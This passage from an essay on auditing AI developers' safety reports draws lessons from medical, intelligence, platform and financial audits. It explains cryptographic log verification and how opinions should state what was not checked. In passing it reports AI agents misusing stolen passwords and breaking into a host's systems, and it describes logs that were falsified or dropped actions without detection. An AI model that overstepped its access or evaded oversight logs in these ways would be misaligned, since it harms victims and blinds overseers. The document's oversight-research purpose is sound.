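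The enquiries are still needed alongside registers, because administrative data alone also miss deaths, according to Grollman, Carty and colleagues in *Potential for epidemiology of pregnancy-associated mortality using administrative data in the UK*. They call the enquiries, which combine reports with registers and other sources, the gold standard for finding these deaths.

MBRRACE-UK can review deaths carefully because there are few of them. Its September 2026 report, *Saving lives, improving mothers' care*, has data on 598 women who died over three years. A large AI developer may have more conversations than that every second, so its auditors can read only a sample.

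The reviews also protect hospitals' anonymity. In NPEU's *UK maternal death rate 20% higher than in 2009–11* (2026), the programme's leader, Marian Knight, says the lessons "do not single out any one maternity unit". This probably makes staff more candid, although it prevents a pregnant woman from using the report to choose a hospital. MBRRACE-UK reviews Irish deaths together with British ones partly because Ireland has so few that the women would otherwise be easier to identify. There are also too few AI developers for anonymity to work. If a review described an agent that attacked a company hosting AI models, most readers would know whose agent it was.

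Reviewing only deaths makes them hard to explain. Oates notes that nobody could tell whether the factors that seemed to contribute to a death were also present in women who survived. The 2025 report partly addresses this problem with 33 women from the most and least deprived areas, matched by region, ethnic group and age. Similarly, an AI auditor who wants to know why agents misuse passwords should read runs in which an agent could have misused one and didn't.

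### Reopening a clinical trial

Drug trials involve two sets of private records. Hospitals hold patients' medical records, and the company paying for the trial holds case report forms, onto which doctors copy each patient's results. Government inspectors visit hospitals and compare the forms with the original records. Because the hospital made those records to treat the patient, they are a better check on the company than anything the company wrote itself.

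Regulators also recalculate results. The FDA, the American drug regulator, asks companies for data on each patient and runs its own analysis. But it inspects few trial sites. In 2007 the US health department's inspector general estimated that the FDA had inspected about 1% of them between 2000 and 2005.

Inspectors can check that no patient is missing from a trial's records by using the random allocation list, which the company draws up before anyone joins. In Study 329, a trial of antidepressants for teenagers, a computer produced 360 numbers and doctors gave out numbered packs of capsules in strict order, so a gap in the numbers would show that a patient was missing. The list doesn't cover people the doctors turned away before allocation, and the available documents don't include the number of possible participants the doctors identified by telephone.

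SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, ran Study 329 in the 1990s. The eight-week trial compared paroxetine with a placebo and an older drug, imipramine, in 275 depressed adolescents. The 2001 article on the trial presented paroxetine as safe and effective. New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data.

*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reached the opposite conclusion from the same trial. The researchers asked GSK whether it would publish a correction, and when it showed no intention of doing so, they analysed the data themselves. After negotiation, GSK put about 77,000 pages of case report forms on a restricted website. The researchers followed the trial's original plan wherever they could, which limited their freedom to choose a method that suited them.

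On the main measure, a depression scale that runs from 0 to 52, scores fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with the placebo. The 1.6-point difference could easily have arisen by chance and was far below the 4 points that the company's plan had treated as large enough to matter to patients.

The original article's favourable results came from four measures that were not in the plan, the only ones it reported as significant. According to SmithKline's internal report, staff added them about two months before anyone learned which patients had received which drug. The researchers repeatedly asked GSK for a document from the time that confirmed this, but found none.

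That internal report tested 28 measures for each of two drugs in two versions of the data, for a total of 112 tests. Even if neither drug had any effect, about 5 or 6 of these tests would be expected to look significant at the usual 5% level. The plan guarded against this by requiring an overall test of all three groups before any two were compared. The published article gave only the pairwise comparisons, and the overall tests that the researchers ran were negative.

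The forms also changed the researchers' assessment of the drug's harms. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD) within the Context of the Trial Reporting* describes how they used the forms of 34% of the participants to reclassify events. The researchers judged that some events the company had filed under "mood lability" were the more serious "suicidality". The invented reviewer who filed an agent's use of a stolen password as an engineering fault made the same sort of error. Recalculating the totals would not have revealed either error, because both were made before the events were counted.

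Le Noury and colleagues accept that others may see them as biased, since doubts about the 2001 article brought some of them together. They made the data available for others to analyse. GSK maintained that the article reflected the "honestly-held views" of its authors and was not false or misleading. The negative result for the main measure is a stronger finding than the count of harms, because it follows the company's own plan. The count depends more on the researchers' judgement, and the two-thirds of patients whose forms they didn't examine may have had other misfiled events.

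An AI auditor should ask for the test plan, with proof of when staff wrote it, and compare it with the results in the system card. The auditor should then reclassify a sample of incidents from the transcripts without seeing the developer's labels.

### Inspectors who can read the warrants

Intelligence agencies keep their targets and methods secret, even from the people they watch. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees these agencies. Judges who work with the Commissioner must approve the most intrusive warrants before they take effect. Inspectors with security clearance later read warrants and their applications, and examine samples of analysts' searches and the written reasons for them.

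The Commissioner sends an annual report to the Prime Minister, who must publish it but may, after consulting the Commissioner, leave out passages that would harm national security or certain other interests. The public can therefore learn how many errors the inspectors found, but rarely whom an error affected. Brundage and colleagues propose similar restrictions for AI audits, in which only some members of the audit team would see the most sensitive information, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

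There is usually no independent record of what an analyst searches for, so inspectors rely on the agency's own logs. But when an agency requests data from a telephone company, the company has its own record of the request, and an inspector can check the agency's log against it.

Inspectors who read warrants can miss how an agency handles the material it collects, as happened with MI5, Britain's domestic security service. In 2019 MI5 told the Commissioner about serious problems in one of its computer systems, where it had not properly controlled how long it kept intercepted material or who could copy it. The Commissioner concluded that MI5 had handled the material unlawfully. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints against the agencies, found very serious failings dating back to late 2014.

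Inspectors could have read every warrant from those years without finding the problem, because it began after the agency had collected the data. Judges approved warrants partly because of assurances about safeguards that did not work properly. An AI auditor who reads only flagged transcripts would miss the same kind of problem, and should also ask for a list of every place where the developer stores transcripts, who can delete them, and when someone last tested the deletion.

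Advance notice can weaken an inspection, as reviews of the FBI show. The FBI must keep a file of documents that support each factual statement in its applications for secret national-security surveillance. In 2020 the U.S. Justice Department's inspector general asked for the files behind 29 applications. The FBI couldn't find four of the files, and the other 25 applications all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements, about 20 per application on average. Earlier internal reviews had told field offices in advance which applications they would check, so staff could gather missing documents first. A developer that knows which transcripts an auditor will request could likewise fill gaps in its records before the audit.

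### Auditing online platforms

Social networks may be the nearest comparison to AI developers, since they also hold billions of private interactions and publish statistics about them. Meta has reviewers label a sample of views on Facebook and Instagram to estimate the share that go to posts that break its rules. In 2022 it published an assessment by EY, which concluded that the figures for the last quarter of 2021 were fairly stated.

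EY judged the figures against criteria that Meta had written. Its opinion gives readers reason to believe that Meta calculated what it said it had calculated. It doesn't show that Meta's definition of hate speech is good or that views were the right unit. An audit that relied on an AI developer's own definition of a "severe" incident would have the same limit.

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor has to explain anything it was unable to audit. Platforms publish the reports but may remove confidential passages from the public version, while regulators receive the full text. The law also limits what other work an auditor may do for the platform.

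Since October 2025, the same law has let researchers ask a national regulator to make a platform give them unpublished data for studies of risks to society. A platform can object that a request would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must suggest another way to supply the data. Platforms may give researchers less access than the rules require. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because X had obstructed researchers' access even to public data.

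Access is also of little use if the data are wrong. Through the Social Science One programme, Facebook gave academics a large dataset about the links people shared and saw. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that it did not match a report Facebook had recently published on its most widely viewed content. Facebook then admitted that the dataset left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not detect.

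The omission was especially damaging to studies of political misinformation, because the remaining users were the more politically engaged ones. Nothing suggests that Facebook did it deliberately. The researchers had no outside list of users to check the dataset against, whereas MBRRACE-UK checks its reports against the registers. Giglietto found the error only because Facebook had published a second figure, and a fault in the logs behind both the dataset and that figure would have gone unnoticed.

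### Does AI have a death register?

No outside body records every interaction with an AI system. Hugging Face's logs cover only one attack, and a business customer's logs cover only its own use. No outsider can confirm the total number of runs inside a developer's company the way a bank can confirm a full account balance.

Records of computing come closest, because every run uses chips and electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks like those of nuclear inspectors: checking that declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. It describes six sources of evidence. Three are security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure electricity use. The other three rely on people, namely whistleblowers, staff interviews and national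 intelligence.

Baker and colleagues say that many of the technical tools don't exist yet or haven't been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. The methods that rely on people are closer to ready but less certain. The proposals also cover only computing that uses thousands of chips for months.

This method would miss small runs. Suppose power meter readings indicate that a developer used 1 million chip-hours in a month, with an error of 3% either way, and the developer's logs account for 970,000. The gap of 30,000 chip-hours is within the error. If a typical agent run uses 5 chip-hours, 6,000 unlogged runs could fit in that gap. The plutonium plant had the same problem.

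Developers could build a closer equivalent of the register by sending an outside body an identifier for each run when it starts. The auditor would then ask for the transcript for each identifier, as MBRRACE-UK asks for the records of a woman whose death nobody reported. A developer could still start a run without sending an identifier, so the meter would remain useful for finding large unreported runs.

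| Method | What an AI auditor can adopt | What AI lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accounts, seals and short-notice visits | Comparing logs with computing use, and asking for transcripts without warning | Precise enough measurements to reveal a small missing run, and treaty rights to inspect |
| Information barriers | Fixed yes-or-no questions about transcripts that nobody reads | Proof that the developer supplied all the transcripts |
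| Confidential enquiries and the death register | Outside experts who review anonymised cases | A state register of interactions, and enough developers to keep each one anonymous |
| Source checks in clinical trials | Dated test plans, and relabelling incidents from the original transcripts | A record of internal runs that someone outside the developer made, as hospitals do for trials |
| Surveillance inspection | Cleared inspectors who read samples and report publicly on errors | Comparable legal powers, and an independent list of the systems to inspect |
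| Platform audits and researcher access | Yearly audits that must explain what the auditor could not examine | An outside count that would reveal missing users or conversations |
| Bank confirmation | Direct replies from customers, victims and cloud providers | One outsider that knows the full total |

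## Verifying by computation without reading the conversations

Most inspection methods need someone to read private records, which privacy law or a customer's contract may forbid. Cryptographic methods can check some facts about records while people read few or none of them. One already helps protect websites, while others have been tested only in small trials.

### Fixing the records before choosing which to read

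A developer that lets an auditor sample its logs could alter some records before handing them over. It can address this suspicion by publishing a hash of the logs beforehand, which is a short number, typically 32 bytes long, computed from their contents. Changing one letter of the logs produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many records into one. Suppose a developer has four records, A to D. It hashes each one, hashes the results for A and B together, does the same for C and D, then hashes those two results together to get the Merkle root. To prove that C was in the set, the developer supplies C, the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B. The auditor can calculate the root from these and compare it with the published one.

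With four records, each check needs two hashes, and every doubling of the set adds one more. Ten million is between 2^23 (about 8.4 million) and 2^24 (about 16.8 million), so each check needs at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. An audit could then work like this:

1. At midnight on 3 March, the developer publishes the Merkle root of the day's 10 million stored records, and how many there are.
2. On 10 March, a public lottery draws its numbers. A program that both sides agreed on earlier turns those numbers into 3,000 positions between 1 and 10 million.
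3. The developer shows the auditor those 3,000 records under a confidentiality agreement, each with its 24 hashes.
4. The auditor calculates the root from each record. If the result differs from the published root, the record is not the one the developer committed to on 3 March.

The hashes for all 3,000 records take up about 2.3 MB. If all 3,000 match and none contains a failure, the auditor can apply the usual upper limit of about 0.1% to the failure rate among the day's stored records.

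The developer should add a long random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, someone with the hash of a short record could guess its contents and test the guess. Users may have a right to delete their conversations. If a user asks for this, the developer can delete the text and keep the hash, but the auditor should count any deleted record in the sample as unexamined.

The web already uses this method to check the certificates that browsers rely on to confirm a website's identity. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes public Merkle-tree logs that let anyone notice a certificate issued by mistake. According to *Right to History* (2026), the system now protects billions of certificates. A log's operator can also prove that today's version contains everything in an earlier one, using at most 26 hashes for a log of 20 million entries. *Certificate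 Transparency Version 2.0* warns that a dishonest operator could show different versions to different people, so an AI developer should send the root of its log to several outside bodies that compare what they receive.

### Running an agreed program inside a secure enclave

If a developer can't open its records to an auditor even under a confidentiality agreement, the two sides could use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything it holds in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The developer would load its transcripts and the auditor would load a classifier. As with the information barrier for warheads, only the result would come out, such as the number of transcripts with a serious failure. The program could also calculate the Merkle root of the transcripts and stop if it didn't match the published one.

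Each side needs to know what program the enclave is running before it sends any data. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a hash of all the software it has loaded. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, then compares the hash with the hash of the software it has inspected. Engineers also call this signed report an attestation, but outsiders can test it, unlike a developer's statement about itself.

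*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which Google tried this with OpenMined, which builds privacy software; MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks; the audit research institute AVERI; and Singapore's AI safety institute. Google wanted to keep the workings of its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model secret, and the evaluators wanted to keep their test questions secret so that no developer could train a model on them. They loaded the model and the questions into an enclave on Google's cloud service. The MLCommons questions, which no model had processed before, covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers.

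The pilot showed that a developer and an evaluator could run such a test without giving each other their secrets. Trask and colleagues don't report how well Gemini scored. The test used prepared questions, so it did not show that the method works on stored conversations with users.

The guarantee was weaker than the design intended. The design lets either side hide parts of its code if an automatic check shows that those parts call only approved functions, which can't send data out. But Google's code used proprietary components that the project couldn't replace in time, so the evaluators couldn't check all of it. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the exact operating system to confirm its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the enclave's report. An enclave is meant to protect data from the company that owns the computer, but Google was the developer, owned the computer and helped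 with the checking. AVERI knew about the proprietary code and accepted the arrangement.

Earlier trials were further from real use. A 2024 pilot by OpenMined, Anthropic and Britain's AISI tested GPT-2, which anyone can download, on five questions from a public biology dataset. The evaluation took under two hours once everything was loaded, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that tests Llama 3.1 in an enclave and sends the signed result to a public registry, where users could check whether the model they are talking to has passed.

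Enclaves slow the computation by less than 5%. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacle, so an auditor planning such a test should allow more time for them than for the computation.

### Proving which model produced an answer

Unlike enclaves, which depend on trust in the chip's manufacturer, zero-knowledge proofs depend only on cryptographic assumptions. A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone check that a calculation was done correctly without seeing the private data in it. A developer could use one to prove that the model whose fingerprint appears in its system card gave a particular answer, or that an agreed classifier rated a hidden transcript as severity 2.

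*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how to check a model's calculations without reading the conversations. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so it can't change them later. It then turns the model's calculations into equations. Most of these are long sums, which the checker can test without repeating them. Testing a sum of about a billion terms (2^30) takes 30 short rounds. In each round, the checker sends a random number and the developer must send back a consistent reply. If the sum is false, the developer will almost certainly fail the test.

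Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but making one is slow. Xia and colleagues report these costs from earlier work and one vendor's blog:

| What the proof covers | Size of model (parameters) | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over a text of 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | Just under 15 minutes |
| A whole generated answer | 124 million | About 1 minute per 174 tokens |
| A whole generated answer | 270 million | About 1 minute per 86 tokens |
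| A generated answer (vendor's claim) | 31 billion | About 1 second per 53 tokens |

A model normally makes one pass for each token it writes. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer one pass at a time would take about 18 days with the 13-billion-parameter model. Systems that prove a whole answer at once avoid much of this repetition, but those that have been independently described run on very small models. The vendor, Attestable, claims a rate about 37 times as high for a model more than 100 times as large as the 270-million-parameter one. That claim has not been peer-reviewed, so an auditor should ask for a demonstration.

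Published proving times for the same software can differ widely. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove an inference by Llama-2-7B, while Xia and colleagues measured about 48 seconds for a 2,048-token prompt. Differences in hardware, input length and what each team timed could explain the gap.

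At 86 tokens a minute, one machine would need about 24 days to prove to an auditor that the 270-million-parameter model had classified 3,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. Proofs for a million such conversations would take 22 years. A developer with hundreds of machines could manage the smaller job, but a model of that size would probably be a poor judge of whether an agent's behaviour was serious.

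Proving a test score may be more practical, because a test can be short. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves a model's score on a 512-token text. This took 16 to 131 seconds for models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters, though the proof covered only some of the model's operations.

A proof that a classifier rated a transcript harmless doesn't show that the transcript was harmless, so people still have to read transcripts to measure the classifier's errors.

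### Adding noise to protect individuals

A program that releases only totals can still reveal what one user discussed. Suppose an auditor asks how many users discussed a rare disease, and the answer is 41. If one user then deletes their account and the answer falls to 40, the auditor learns that this user discussed the disease.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. It guarantees that including or excluding any one person's data changes the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is a number the two sides choose. A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, one person can make an answer at most about 11% more likely. This guarantee holds whatever else the reader knows, unlike the protection from Clio's minimum group sizes. The US Census Bureau used the method to publish results from the 2020 census.

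The most common method for counts draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, in which large errors are exponentially less likely than small ones. If each person can change the count by at most one, the chance that the error exceeds t is e^(−εt). Setting this to 5% gives t = ln(20) ÷ ε, so 95% of errors are smaller than about 3 ÷ ε.

| True number of cases | Usual range of answers at ε = 1 (±3) | Usual range of answers at ε = 0.1 (±30) |
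|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 49,997 to 50,003 | 49,970 to 50,030 |
| 200 | 197 to 203 | 170 to 230 |
| 10 | 7 to 13 | −20 to 40 |

The noise barely affects common behaviour but can hide rare events completely. OpenAI's simulation counted 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. If OpenAI had protected each task at ε = 0.1, noise alone could have changed the difference between the two counts by up to about 41 in either direction, with 95% confidence. The real difference was 39, so a reader could not have been sure that Astra did better.

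Asking more questions makes each answer less accurate, because the privacy losses add up. If the two sides allow a total ε of 1 for an audit and the auditor splits it equally among 50 questions, each answer has an ε of 0.02 and a usual error of ±150. The noise must also increase if one person can account for several cases. A larger sample helps, since the noise doesn't grow with the number of users. Something that affects one user in 100,000 produces about 10 cases among a million users but 200 among 20 million, and at ε = 0.1 only the second count is useful.

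An auditor who wants to know whether a single catastrophic incident took place should not use differential privacy, because it is designed to hide whether any one person's data is in the dataset. The auditor needs the developer to open the relevant record.

A dishonest developer could also draw the noise several times and publish the most favorable answer. If the true count is 34 and the developer draws the noise nine times at ε = 0.1, the lowest answer would typically be about 15. The auditor could prevent this by having an enclave add the noise once. Xia and colleagues also describe a proof that a training program added the noise its developer declared, though so far only for small networks.

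### Interactions that nobody recorded

These methods can prove facts about the data that the developer supplied, but not that the developer recorded every interaction. In the invented case of the agents that misused a password, 10 of the 100 incidents within the report's scope never reached the logs. A Merkle root would show that the other 90 records had not changed, an enclave could count them, and a zero-knowledge proof could confirm the classifier's ratings. None of these would reveal the missing 10. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident logging system for agents, states that completeness is not one of the system's goals.

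In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the software that runs an agent writes a false log. They had one program chain its log entries with hashes, so that any later edit would show. Then they made it leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The hashes verified on all 28 logs, because the entries were already false when the program wrote them.

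Logs can also omit actions by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used program for coding agents, accepts one action at a time. When a model sent several, the program rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs, its logs lacked actions the model had requested. Of the 16 agent programs that Dai and colleagues examined, none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program.

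An independent record of the same runs could fill this gap. Dai and colleagues put a second logger outside the agent's software to record its messages to the model and the processes and files on the computer, two points the software could not avoid. They then checked each log against the other. In runs with a model from a third company, using rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier set of runs, an AI model that read the altered logs without the second logger's record noticed only about half of the changes.

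The outside logger would be no help if its operator changed it, so Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls in those runs. Every copy matched. A business customer could use the same check, since the provider is a separate company. The check wouldn't work for agents inside OpenAI or Anthropic, where the developer is also the provider, so an outside body would have to run the second logger there. The experiment was also small, with five programs and tasks of at most seven minutes.

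For conversations with the public, developers could borrow another idea from Certificate Transparency. A website's certificate normally comes with a signed receipt from the log, and anyone with the receipt can later demand proof that the log contains the certificate. A chatbot could give each user a signed receipt containing the hash of their conversation. The user's software could check it against the next day's Merkle root without showing the conversation to anyone. If a random 3,000 users checked and found all their conversations included, the developer had probably left out fewer than 0.1% of the conversations with receipts. This check wouldn't cover internal runs, because nobody outside the company holds receipts for them.

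Physical measurements could reveal some hidden work in the data centre. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to one AI chip's power cable, recorded the chip's normal work, then looked for anything different. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But it would be unlikely to notice an unlogged conversation, which uses the chip in the same way as a logged one. The monitor could also fail without warning. When Kimpson added 18 short recordings of training to the 340 that set the alarm's threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training and raised no alarm on normal work.

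Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a more complete solution in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. A second processor would sit beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof case and could sign statements about what the chip did. Nobody has built a production version, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that several technical problems remain.

An auditor who needs a method that is available now should ask the developer for a daily Merkle root of its stored records. This uses established methods, and an ordinary server could probably calculate it within an hour. It wouldn't reveal missing records, but the developer would have to decide what to store before knowing which records an auditor would ask to see.

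## Writing an opinion that states what was not checked

An auditor who has tested everything the developer was willing to show still has to write a conclusion that other people will rely on. Financial auditors use standard wording in their opinions so that readers can tell how much work the auditor did and whether evidence was missing.

### How reasonable and limited assurance read

An auditor who gives reasonable assurance states the conclusion directly, as in this model wording from the IAASB's general assurance standard: "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects". An error is material if it could affect readers' decisions. An auditor who gives limited assurance writes only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material error.

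People easily misread a limited-assurance conclusion. An auditor who read 3 transcripts and one who read 3,000 could both truthfully write that nothing had come to their attention. The standard therefore requires a limited-assurance report to summarise the work and to warn that it gives substantially less assurance than a full engagement. If something suggests a material error, the auditor must also investigate until it is clear whether there is one.

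### Opinions when something is wrong or missing

An auditor who can't give a clean opinion has three alternatives. Under IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the choice depends on whether the auditor found an error or lacked evidence, and on whether the problem is pervasive. A problem is pervasive if it extends beyond particular items, affects a substantial proportion of the whole, or concerns a disclosure that readers need to understand the rest.

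The table applies these rules to an invented safety report with ten figures.

| | Material but confined | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found an error | Qualified opinion: one figure, the number of banned accounts, is wrong | Adverse opinion: the counting program left out every run that used a helper agent, so all ten figures are wrong |
| The auditor lacked evidence | Qualified opinion: the logs behind one figure no longer exist | Disclaimer of opinion: the developer refused access to the transcripts behind all ten figures |

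A qualified opinion is favourable "except for" a particular problem. If the auditor found an error, the exception covers its "effects", and if evidence was missing, it covers the "possible effects". A hurried reader could miss the word "possible", so an auditor of AI systems should also state plainly whether they found an error or lacked evidence.

In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give any opinion and explains why. The auditor can't state that an audit took place, only that the company engaged them to do one. But under IAASA's standard, the auditor must still describe any other problem they know of that would have changed a normal opinion.

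When management restricts the work after the audit has begun, the auditor must ask it to lift the restriction. If it refuses, the auditor tells the board and looks for the evidence elsewhere. If that fails and the possible errors are pervasive, the auditor should withdraw where the law and circumstances allow, and otherwise disclaim an opinion.

### When a reader of curated reports must decline

The IAASB standard describes a case in which a customer hires an auditor to examine a company's public information without the company's cooperation. The company may ignore the auditor's questions, and the auditor may then lack the evidence to support a conclusion.

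An auditor who has only a developer's curated reports must decline to give an opinion on any claim that depends on unpublished interactions. This includes how common a behaviour is, whether it never happens, whether a list of incidents is complete, whether a safeguard works in ordinary use, and whether the system is safe overall.

A reader who has only public evidence can still check the arithmetic, point out contradictions between documents, confirm single events from independent records and refute a claim that something never happens. Public evidence can therefore justify an unfavourable opinion much more easily than a favourable one.

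Being unable to carry out a particular test isn't always a scope limitation. If a developer won't release transcripts of an attack but the victim's logs establish its date and method, the auditor has enough evidence on those two points. There is usually no such alternative evidence for a rate across all interactions.

Before starting, an auditor should decide whether they expect to be able to get the evidence they need. If they don't, the IAASB standard generally bars them from accepting the engagement. They can still publish their work, but should call it something like "a review of published claims". The IAASB warns that saying a review was done "by reference to" its standard may mislead readers.

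### The four AI Assurance Levels

A reader can't tell from the terms "limited assurance" and "reasonable assurance" whether an auditor could have caught a developer that was lying. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) partly to give readers that information.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Access | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
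| AAL-1, limited | Most of what the company says | Several versions of one model, with safety filters on or off, plus some internal documents and interviews, for weeks or a few months | Feasible, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | That the areas sampled are typical, and that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Samples of training and testing logs, computing records, past incidents and staff from several teams, for months at least | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
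| AAL-3, high | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Any system, process or decision, over several years | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Almost nothing, except that nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Continuous tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections and several independently chosen teams | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

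Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

Some agreements made since January go beyond AAL-1. METR's staff have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, which on paper comes close to AAL-2. OpenAI's terms with Apollo seem further from AAL-2, because Apollo mostly talks to staff approved in advance.

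An audit based only on published reports falls below AAL-1, because the auditor has no special access to the model, no internal documents and no interviews. Selective reporting is a particular problem, since Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to detect cherry-picked results only at AAL-2 and above. Even at AAL-2, an auditor may be unable to verify claims about customers' conversations, because samples of training and testing logs don't show what customers experienced.

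A high assurance level applies only to what the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor correctly finds that a company's main product is well controlled but misses a riskier internal tool. The opinion should therefore name the systems it covers and not describe the company as a whole.

### Wording each conclusion by its strength

The IAASB standard lets an auditor give separate conclusions on different parts of a report. This suits curated reports, which often mix events backed by good evidence with rates that can't be tested. An auditor can describe most claims that the evidence doesn't contradict with one of three phrases.

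| Wording | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Established | Independent evidence supports the claim, and no other explanation is reasonable | It is established that AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. |
| Consistent with the evidence | Nothing contradicts the claim, but the evidence could look the same if it were false | Anthropic's figure of fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions is consistent with the published evidence, which could look the same if the true figure were ten times higher. |
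| Not assessable | The auditor can't obtain evidence that would settle the claim | The rate of serious misbehaviour in Astra's real internal runs is not assessable, because OpenAI published only a simulation. |

If the evidence contradicts a claim, the auditor should simply write that it is wrong.

A developer can quote "consistent with the evidence" as if it were praise, so the auditor should always state what other conclusions the evidence would fit, as in the Anthropic example. Vague approval such as "in substantial compliance" is worse, and the IAASB warns that it may mislead.

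An auditor who writes "not assessable" should give the reason. The records may have been lost by accident, the event may have ended before the audit began, or the developer may have refused access. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an adverse inference when a developer refuses access without adequate justification. An auditor who does so should put the inference in its own sentence and label it, so that readers can distinguish it from findings based on the records.

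### An expiry condition

An auditor's conclusion covers a past period. Under the IAASB standard, a conclusion about a process doesn't extend to whether it will keep working. Readers will probably assume it does unless the opinion has an end date.

Brundage and colleagues propose that each certification list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse when one of them changes materially. They concede that there is no agreed threshold for a material change. Kalkar and colleagues add that a finding shouldn't transfer automatically to another use, group of users or country. For example, a hospital that gives a model access to patients' records shouldn't rely on an audit of the same model as a coding agent for engineers.

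An outside auditor also can't see every change. A developer might alter a monitor's threshold without telling anyone, so an opinion based on public documents needs a fixed expiry date as well as a list of triggers. Three months seems reasonable for a model that its developer updates often, though no standard sets this period.

Auditors needn't keep testing after they sign, but under the IAASB standard they should respond if they learn of something that would have changed the report. For an AI audit, that could mean publishing a correction in the same place as the original report.

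### A specimen opinion

Northmere is an invented developer. Its report describes 12 cases and gives one percentage, and a customer has asked an auditor how far to rely on it.

> In this review of Northmere's published claims, dated 1 December 2026, the auditor gives no opinion on how often Northmere's agents use passwords without permission, because the rate cannot be assessed. Northmere describes 12 cases from January to June 2026 and states that such misuse occurred in 0.3% of the agent runs it reviewed. Three of the cases are established, because the affected companies confirmed the dates and the access directly to the auditor. The other nine rest on Northmere's account. They are consistent with the evidence, but the evidence could look the same if Northmere had described them wrongly. Northmere wrote that it had reviewed a quarter of its runs, which the auditor could not test. If Northmere's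 figures and its reviewers' judgements are right, misuse occurred in between 0.08% and 75% of all runs. The upper limit is very unlikely, but the auditor has no evidence with which to lower it. Northmere refused to provide transcripts, the list from which it chose the 12 cases, or any test of its reviewers' accuracy, so the auditor checked none of these. A random sample of all runs, drawn by the auditor, could support an opinion on the rate. A serious case that reviewers had dismissed would cast doubt on the 0.3%. This review expires on 28 February 2027, or earlier if Northmere releases a new model, changes its agents' permissions or revises its report.

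The bounds use the worst-case method for unreviewed interactions. The victims could confirm that someone had used their passwords, but probably not that Northmere's agent had done it. For that, the auditor relies on Northmere's admission, which goes against its interests.

The refusal to give an opinion comes first because people often quote only the opening sentence. The review also gives no verdict on the report as a whole. If the customer had asked for one, the auditor would have had to disclaim an opinion. Under IAASA's standard, the auditor could not then have given a clean opinion on the three confirmed cases, because it would contradict the disclaimer on the whole.

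### Does a qualified opinion lend the developer credibility?

Critics can object that most people will never read the qualifications and will trust the developer more because a respected organisation reviewed it. Wirecard, for example, summarised KPMG's findings in a way that made an unfinished inquiry look like approval. Kalkar and colleagues argue more broadly that getting used to evaluation on developers' terms entrenches a narrow, developer-centred idea of what evaluation is for.

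A light review should reassure customers very little. Suppose 20 of 100 developers are hiding a serious problem, and a review limited to what developers choose to show catches 2 of the 20. The other 98 developers pass, and 18 of them (about 18%) are still hiding something. A customer who thought the risk was 20% should now think it is 18%. If the words "independently reviewed" make that customer stop worrying, the review has done harm even if every sentence in it is true. A deeper audit that caught 18 of the 20 would leave only 2 among the 82 that passed, or about 2%.

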